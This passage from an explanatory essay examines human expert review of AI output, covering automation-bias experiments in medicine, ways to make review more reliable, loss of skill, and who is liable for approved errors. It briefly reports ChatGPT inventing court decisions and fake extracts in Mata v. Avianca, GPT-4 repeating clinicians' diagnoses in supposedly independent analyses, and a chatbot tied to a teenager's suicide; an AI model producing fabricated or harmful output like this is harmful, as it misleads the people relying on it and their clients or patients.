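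The reviewers had advantages that most reviewers lack. They had already answered the question without the AI, and they knew which approaches were worth trying. They spent days on the review, and no work was waiting for their approval. A conference reviewer may have a few hours and little knowledge of the exact question. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. In an earlier test by the company Sakana, one of three AI-written papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop where reviewers did not know who had written each paper.

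The study has limits as a test of expert review. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Both papers also had obvious flaws. They were hard to read and over the page limit, so an ordinary reviewer might have rejected them too. Other AI systems had criticised the drafts and found many of the same faults, but they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents that wrote the papers responded mostly by adding caveats. Because neither paper was good, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

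The graders were also judging work they could do themselves, and had done better. Their success therefore supports assigning review to people who know the task, but it isn't evidence that experts can judge work beyond their own skill. A hospital that reviewed this way, with its doctors working out every case independently, would save none of their time.

### Naito's case for narrower use

Naito draws a stronger conclusion in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed when he first posted it. He argues that as AI becomes more capable, institutions should use it less widely where errors have severe consequences. He reasons that people remain legally liable but have a biological limit on how much they can take in, and that economic pressure pushes AI output past that limit, so their approval becomes a formality.

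*Flow-by-Flow* states the argument mathematically. Let V be the number of items to review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. Proper review requires V × L ≤ C. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and the reviewers' time doesn't grow, the workload will eventually exceed it. If reviewers start with twice as much time as they need and the workload grows by 30% a year, they will run out of time after ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Doubling the staff would add only another 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much each person may submit and how much work reviewers take on.

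Some evidence suggests that overload makes review worse. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. But the example leaves out the benefits of the extra good applications. If those were for new medicines, patients might be better off overall despite the extra mistakes. The argument for narrower use is stronger where extra output brings little benefit, as with a flood of weak patent applications.

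The model is also only a theory. Naito has not measured any institution's capacity, and his estimate that his proposal would delay overload by about three years comes from simulations with assumed growth rates. The model requires every item to get a full human review, so it would not apply to a system that had earned enough trust for people to review only a sample of its work. Naito also limits it to fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people are accountable and anyone may submit work. This excludes some mathematics, because Lean can check proofs mechanically.

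Naito also excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because software that produces more reports doesn't increase the number of patients. That exception may be weaker than it seems. The company that He and colleagues studied controlled who could submit code, yet the load on each reviewer roughly doubled in about a year as its own developers used AI more. A hospital that cut its radiology staff because the software was fast could create the same shortage of reviewers without admitting more patients.

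## How expert review can be made more reliable

A radiologist with plenty of time can still defer to the software, so having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee good review. Researchers have tried changing when reviewers see the software's answer and what information comes with it. Some of these changes make reviewers more likely to reject correct outputs as well as incorrect ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

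The simplest remedy is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. She then has to work through the case herself, and she can't overlook a disagreement with the software. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people reason. Checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis are other examples.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing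 the suggestion, depending on the design.

When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with the forcing designs and 49% with no AI at all. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Accuracy over all the meals was about the same with forcing as without it (57% against 56%), so people must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. With that trade-off, forcing reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

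The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a hospital lets its staff choose the interface they like best, they might therefore pick the one that makes them most likely to accept the system's errors.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, made a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight saw them only after giving provisional answers.

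The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's estimates changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards, although they had disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the radiologists who saw its estimates from the start. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. These differences are in the same direction as in the meal experiment, but with so few participants they could be due to chance.

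Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so answering before seeing the AI's flags didn't slow the radiologists down. Seeing the flags early mattered mostly for findings that weren't urgent. On critical findings, the two groups confirmed the AI's flags about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists took more care with those findings anyway.

When the AI is more capable, having clinicians decide first has a clearer disadvantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. The clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored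 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group, so following its advice usually helped. These scores don't show which order better protects clinicians from wrong advice, which is the reason for having them decide first.

The trial also exposed a flaw in letting the system see clinicians' answers before it gives its own. When the clinicians went first, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when the AI went first. A reviewer could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. The software should therefore finish its answer without seeing the clinician's, and the hospital should show it to her only after she has committed to her own.

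*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls AI a "second reader" when radiologists decide before seeing its output. The guide cites several studies of chest scans in which readers worked faster, and performed only slightly worse, when they saw the software's marks from the start. Deciding first may therefore take longer in some work, though it took the veterinary radiologists no extra time.

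A hospital could send every disagreement between the reviewer's first answer and the software's to a second expert, rather than rely on reviewers to change their minds. Fogliato's radiologists were unlikely to seek a second opinion unprompted, since those who had answered first were less inclined to ask a colleague when the AI disagreed with them. The hospital would have to pay for the extra readings, and automatic referral would still miss cases in which the reviewer and the software made the same mistake.

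### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation should help a reviewer find errors in an AI's reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom use explanations this way, because weighing each one takes effort, and instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If that is right, an explanation helps when checking it takes much less work than redoing the case. For example, a reviewer can easily check a link from a sentence in a discharge summary to the note it came from, or a benefit refusal that names the missing payslip, but not a fluent paragraph about why the conclusion is sound.

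Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats for AI advice in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

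Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 2.5 with a list of possible diagnoses, but both gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

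The researchers' own figures only partly support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the plain output (30.6%). Some of the step-by-step format's advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer gave a significant gain. However, this excluded the cases where the format might have mattered most, and the format still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness.

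The list of five diagnoses did worst. When the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted it 80.0% of the time. Doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering anything else. The percentages for wrong advice are uncertain because GPT-4 made a mistake in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. One or two unusually misleading cases could have changed them a lot.

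Explanations also can't help with a tumour that the software leaves unmarked, since there is no mark to explain.

### Warnings about accuracy

Some researchers have tried to tell reviewers when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric rating and a coloured traffic light.

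The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In the same team's 2025 trial, wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings might recover about half of that loss. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The report of the new trial is also a preprint, and FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists only one site, in Lahore.

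The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught. It also doesn't show which warning helped. The benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't help physicians identify which recommendations to doubt, so the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement.

The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families, which reviewed the recommendation before the physician did. The errors were fairly easy for them to catch, because the researchers had planted them and the reviewing models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When errors arise naturally, models trained on similar text may share them, and the light would then be green when it should be red. If the three models do catch most errors, a developer could also have them correct the recommendation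 before any physician sees it. The case for showing the light to a physician is strongest when the models disagree and the physician can find information the models lack.

Showing the AI's confidence has helped less. In one of Buçinca's ordinary designs, the AI gave its confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. A stronger version makes the AI withhold its low-confidence answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but that clinicians also missed more problems (false negatives). A hospital that uses software that withholds answers should therefore count missed problems separately, because an average accuracy figure would not show them.

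### Planted errors

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real weapon. To keep them alert, airports use software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. She sees more targets than she otherwise would, and her employer learns how many she misses.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have shown that people overlook rare targets. In a 2007 laboratory study, they found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped volunteers keep finding rare ones afterwards. The volunteers searched images without an AI system's opinion, so the result may not fully apply to a radiologist whose software has just passed a mammogram as clean.

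A hospital could adapt the method by adding old mammograms with confirmed cancers that the software had missed. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year might otherwise encounter only five such cancers. Adding 50 would increase her reading load by 1% and bring that number to 55, but it would also roughly triple the total number of cancers in her reading list, from about 25 to 75. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without her noticing. She might then call back more healthy women, so the hospital should track those recalls too.

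Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors resemble the software's real ones. If they come from older equipment or look cruder than the rest, reviewers will learn to recognise them. The system must also remove every planted case before it reaches a patient's record, which is easy with an archived mammogram but harder with a false sentence in a live discharge summary. A benefits agency could use closed files. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, because secret tests would give them reason to distrust their employer.

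### How to measure a reviewer

A deployer can plant test cases in reviewers' work to measure their detection rate and false override rate, which ordinary records don't show. Good test cases have known answers, either because a later event such as a biopsy settled them or because several specialists judged them without seeing the AI's output. The deployer runs its software on these cases and keeps the software's own mistakes, which are more realistic than invented ones. Reviewers then handle the cases during normal work, at normal speed.

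The time reviewers spend is a poor measure of how well they review. Fogliato's two groups spent the same time on each X-ray but responded differently to the AI's flags. Agreement rates are misleading too, partly because they depend on the software as well as the reviewer. If a software update halves the AI's errors, agreement will rise even if the reviewer does nothing differently. Overriding a wrong output doesn't always correct it, either. Spitzer's radiologists typed in their own diagnoses, so one who rejected GPT-4's wrong answer could still have entered another wrong one.

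The test also needs an unaided baseline to show which errors reviewers would have made without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. In 120 readings where the AI showed a wrong answer, they reached the right diagnosis in only 26 (21.7%). Their final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 readings, but in 81 of those they had already been wrong without AI. In the other 12, they had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Without AI, they could have been right in at most 39 of the 120.

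Measuring how well radiologists perform without the software helps a hospital choose a remedy. Suppose one radiologist finds 40 of 50 cancers on her own, but only 25 of them when the software has left them unmarked. She is able to find most of them, so deciding before she sees the software's answer may help her. Another radiologist finds 20 on her own and 19 with the software. Hiding its answer would do almost nothing for her, so she needs training or a second reader.

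Small tests measure a reviewer's accuracy only roughly. If she corrects 30 of 50 wrong outputs, her true detection rate could be from about 46% to 72%, given sampling error. If she wrongly overrides 10 of 500 correct outputs, her true false override rate could be from about 1% to 3.6%. This uncertainty matters a lot when the software is accurate, because even a small false override rate can add as many errors as she corrects. Most departments would therefore need to pool their reviewers' results, and could identify individual reviewers only if they did much worse than the rest.

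### Time and the power to refuse

A hospital can also use testing to limit workload, by measuring the detection rate at several reading speeds and setting the limit at the pace where the rate begins to fall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a fall, because it found that trained pathology experts relied more on an AI system's advice when they were short of time. Automation bias became more severe under time pressure but not more frequent, so a hospital that counted only how often reviewers were misled would have missed the effect.

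Reviewers may prefer to check fewer outputs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks, or on points the AI had awarded wrongly because of weaknesses they had learned to recognise. These findings describe how the work felt, not how many errors people caught, and focusing on borderline marks would miss any answer the AI had marked confidently but wrongly.

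Faas and colleagues build on earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. A Polish job-centre adviser whose manager had forbidden changes could meet the last three conditions and still be ineffective as a safeguard, because she would lack the means to intervene.

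A deployer can compare how reviewers perform in an anonymous test with how they perform in daily work. If they correct an error in the test but let the same kind of error through at work, lack of skill is an unlikely cause. They may be rushed, or afraid of what will happen if they override the system. The deployer can then examine what happened to people who did override it, including whether a manager reversed their decisions or marked them down for slowness.

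When an expert rejects an AI system's output, the rejection should also reach someone who can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the radiologist who corrects one report from the people who watch results across many cases and can have the system retrained. Without the second group, radiologists could keep correcting the same fault while no one repairs it. According to the framework, poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Reviewers may also check more carefully when they know they will have to justify their decisions, but only if they have the time and power to do so.

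### Loss of skill

All of these remedies assume that the reviewer can still do the work without the software. The best-known evidence that she may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for detecting polyps. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from about 28% to about 22%. If the patients were similar in both periods, doctors after the change missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would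 previously have found one.

The study was observational, and other explanations fit the figures. The patients may have differed, and there was no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software to show whether detection was falling anyway. Critics pointed out that the centres were performing many more colonoscopies after the change, so tired or hurried doctors could account for part of the fall. Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability built up over years. They may have kept their skill but searched less actively once they were used to having growths pointed out. That would harm patients just as much, but it might be quicker to reverse.

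*AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 88% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey were concerned about losing skills, and that concern was highest among those with ten years or less in practice. These are opinions and don't show that anyone's skill has declined. Respondents most often used AI to summarise research and document care, so many were probably thinking about future effects on their diagnostic ability.

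The usual proposal is regular practice without AI. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox recommends that institutions require it, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. The article cites no evidence that such practice works for people who review AI output. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors were still performing colonoscopies without the software when their detection rate fell, so if the fall was real, some unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

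Feedback may make expert review more reliable. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can repeat the mistake for months. She would find out at once if she practised on cases with known answers. She could get something similar during ordinary work by judging each case unaided, then seeing the software's answer as a second opinion. Neither Fogliato nor Everett tested whether deciding first preserves skill over time. A good trial would assign some departments to decide first and others to see the AI's answer immediately, then test everyone without AI a year later.

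A hospital can start keeping its own records without waiting for that trial. It can test its reviewers without AI before it installs the software, then repeat the test every year on new cases of similar difficulty. If it starts testing only after installation, it will have no earlier scores for comparison and may not notice if its reviewers have already become worse.

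## Who is held liable now for an approved error

Few liability rules specifically cover AI errors that an expert has approved, so courts mostly apply the ordinary law of negligence. The injured person has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care and harmed her by breaching it. She could sue the reviewer, the deployer or the developer, and usually starts with the reviewer. A hospital's test results for its reviewers could one day be evidence in such a lawsuit.

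### The standard of care and the signature

In medicine, a breach means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would do in the same circumstances. The standard concerns conduct rather than results, so a radiologist who misses a tumour that most of her colleagues would also have missed has probably not been negligent.

Countries differ in who applies the standard. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that American jurors usually choose between the opinions of experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Neither country has had enough negligence cases about medical AI to show how closely a careful doctor must check its output.

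The claim falls on the person who signed because she owed the patient a duty and made the last decision before the harm. The radiologist's job was to check the software, so she can't easily defend herself by saying that she trusted it. Radiologists are also familiar targets of malpractice claims. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

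The person who signed off on an error may not be the one who pays for it. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by giving radiologists forty seconds per mammogram. In England, a patient normally sues the NHS trust, and NHS Resolution handles the claim. Many American doctors are not hospital employees, so patients sue them by name and their malpractice insurers pay. In both countries, the court still examines what the doctor did.

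Developers are harder to sue. American courts often hold that the maker of a drug or medical device fulfills its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on. Some courts have also doubted that software is a "product" under product liability law. Even if a patient overcomes both obstacles, she has to show that a defect in the software caused her harm even though a doctor approved its output. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that this is especially difficult if nobody can explain how the system reached its answer. Contracts can also move the cost back to the customer. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association is targeting vendors' indemnification clauses, which can require one party to a contract to cover the other's legal losses.

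Developers have less protection when no professional checks the output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app that her teenage son had used before his suicide. No expert had approved the chatbot's messages, so the company could not blame a reviewer.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (SC-2022-0847, published by Justia) shows how a reviewer's role can protect a developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the result to a licence that left final medical decisions to the doctors. The licence mattered, but the court's opinion also gives several other reasons.

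In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, because his family wanted to know whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father. The clinic used a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

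The software put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, and according to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later from a congenital heart condition. The doctor later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images while Sampson was alive. HeartWise had received only the measurements, and the doctor only a report based on them, so the review lacked the independent evidence that would have made it useful.

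Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two of its doctors. She argued that HeartWise was liable because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. The court agreed that such an injury was foreseeable, but held that under the licence HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. In her complaint, she had instead accused HeartWise of misreading tests and failing to diagnose Sampson, which were the doctors' responsibilities.

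Her evidence would not have supported the missing allegations anyway, because neither of her medical experts testified that the software should have flagged a problem. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme designed for people in their fifties, and said he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal, she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but she had not alleged that in her complaint and her experts had not said it. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under a state malpractice law that both sides agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

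All nine justices agreed that the negligence case against HeartWise should fail. But a majority revived the claim that HeartWise had committed fraud in its advertising, because there was evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, who had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims. It sent the case back without deciding whether anybody was liable for Sampson's death.

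The decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that a developer can escape liability by writing "the doctor decides" into its licence. The Alabama court did not have to decide a case in which a patient alleged, with expert evidence, that the software's threshold was wrong. The decision also binds only Alabama's courts, and the software, which applied set protocols to a list of measurements, was much simpler than most current medical AI.

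### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Courts have far more experience with lawyers who approve AI errors, because a judge can find an invented citation by looking it up. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a reply using ChatGPT, which invented court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without reading any of the cases.

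Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find several of the decisions, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They submitted extracts, which ChatGPT had also invented. Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom the filing had falsely named as the author of a decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still ensure that their filings are accurate. He also said he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the problem when Avianca raised it.

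LoDuca's position is close to that of a radiologist who countersigns a report. LoDuca had not used ChatGPT, and he trusted a colleague of many years. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. In 1989, the US Supreme Court called this responsibility personal and nondelegable. At that time a court could punish only the person who signed, but since a 1993 rule change, a firm is normally held responsible alongside its lawyer.

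Judge Castel needed proof of bad faith because he had raised the issue of sanctions himself, but courts have since punished lawyers who merely failed to check their filings. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers over a filing against Walmart that cited eight invented cases. The lawyer who drafted it with his firm's own AI tool had to pay $3,000, and the two who signed it without checking had to pay $1,000 each.

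This strictness is easier to justify in law than in medicine. A citation is so easy to verify that a lawyer who cites an invented case almost certainly did not check it, whereas a radiologist can look carefully at a scan and still miss a tumour. Judges also depend on lawyers' citations and sometimes fail to catch invented ones, as happened in Georgia in 2025. They have direct power over the lawyers who appear before them but none over an AI company that is not part of the case.

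These penalties hold lawyers accountable but do not compensate their clients. The fine Castel imposed went to the court, and on the same day he dismissed Mata's claim as filed too late. A client who lost a good case because of an invented citation would have to sue her lawyer separately and usually prove that she would otherwise have won.

The penalties have not stopped the problem from spreading. By late 2025, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving material invented by AI, most of them from that year. In July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, although only one had used ChatGPT. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

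Her conclusion is plausible, but the count can't prove it. Lawyers use AI much more than they did in 2023, and judges and opponents now look for invented citations, so the share of AI-assisted filings that contain one could be falling while the total rises. Many of the decisions also concern people without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. Researchers could test whether penalties work by checking the citations in a random sample of filings from courts with harsh and lenient records. These checks can be automated at low cost, unlike most expert review.

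### The EU's revised product rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue the developer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

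An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release, and a developer can be liable for a defect that it introduced in an update.

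The rules on evidence help claimants who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

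The provision most relevant to expert review covers harm with more than one cause. If defective software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist signs a report calling the scan normal, the developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that she should have noticed the tumour. It may be able to recover part of the money from her hospital under national law, but that dispute does not delay the patient's compensation. The developer also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, so the licence in *Sampson* would not have helped HeartWise as it did there.

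The patient still has to prove a defect, and one missed tumour may not be enough. Radiologists miss tumours too, and nobody is entitled to expect software to find every one. She would have a stronger case if the software missed a type of tumour its developer claimed it could detect, or if it performed much worse on her hospital's equipment. The developer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless her country has removed that defence.

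The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for professional property and data. A wrongly refused benefit or loan is a purely financial loss, so the directive does not cover it. The Dutch parents could not have used it to claim compensation for the money that the tax authority took from them.

The hospital and the radiologist remain subject to national negligence law, unless the hospital substantially modifies the software and becomes responsible for it as a manufacturer would be. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims over AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025,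 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The withdrawal matters less for expert review than it might seem, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision that caused the harm. The Commission reasoned that the damage in those cases could be traced to the person. The evidence on automation bias casts doubt on this usual view of reviewers. If a radiologist misses a tumour she would have found without the software, she has made the final decision, but the software has helped cause the mistake.

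### Mock jurors and the overruled flag

American jurors may also blame the reviewer more because the software was there. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by asking more than 1,300 adults to each judge one of two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. One case involved a missed brain bleed and the other a missed lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the group sizes as 652 and 682.

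Each participant read one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist had not used AI. In the other four, the AI had either missed the problem too or flagged it, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI was wrong.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that when a radiologist dismissed a problem the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report that participants judged a radiologist whose AI had also missed the problem much as they judged one who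 had no AI.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. If the rate is low, participants may reason that a bleed that a good system missed must have been hard to see. When the radiologist dismissed a flag, the relevant figure is the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms. A radiologist who sees many false alarms has a better excuse for dismissing a flag that turned out to be real, but citing this figure would probably hurt the defence if the software seldom raises false alarms.

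In the team's second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged the bleed. In the other, she had also read the scan beforehand. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read once had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read twice, according to Penn State.

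Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading. The percentages work out to about 40% more likely, a gap of 22 percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, the true gap could be between 11 and 33 points, allowing for sampling error alone.

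Both radiologists reached the same wrong answer and did the patient the same harm, so participants were judging how they reached it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag. Participants may have thought that someone who looked twice had tried harder.

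### Agreement with the AI as a defence

Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis, and included people who resemble the experts German courts appoint. They repeated an American experiment with 2,000 adults from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants. In the invented case, an AI system recommends a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

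The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received, which separates the effect of the AI's support from the effect of following standard care.

| Treatment given | AI's advice | US adults (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German adults (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | For it | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| **Standard** | Against it | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| **Non-standard** | For it | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
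| **Non-standard** | Against it | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

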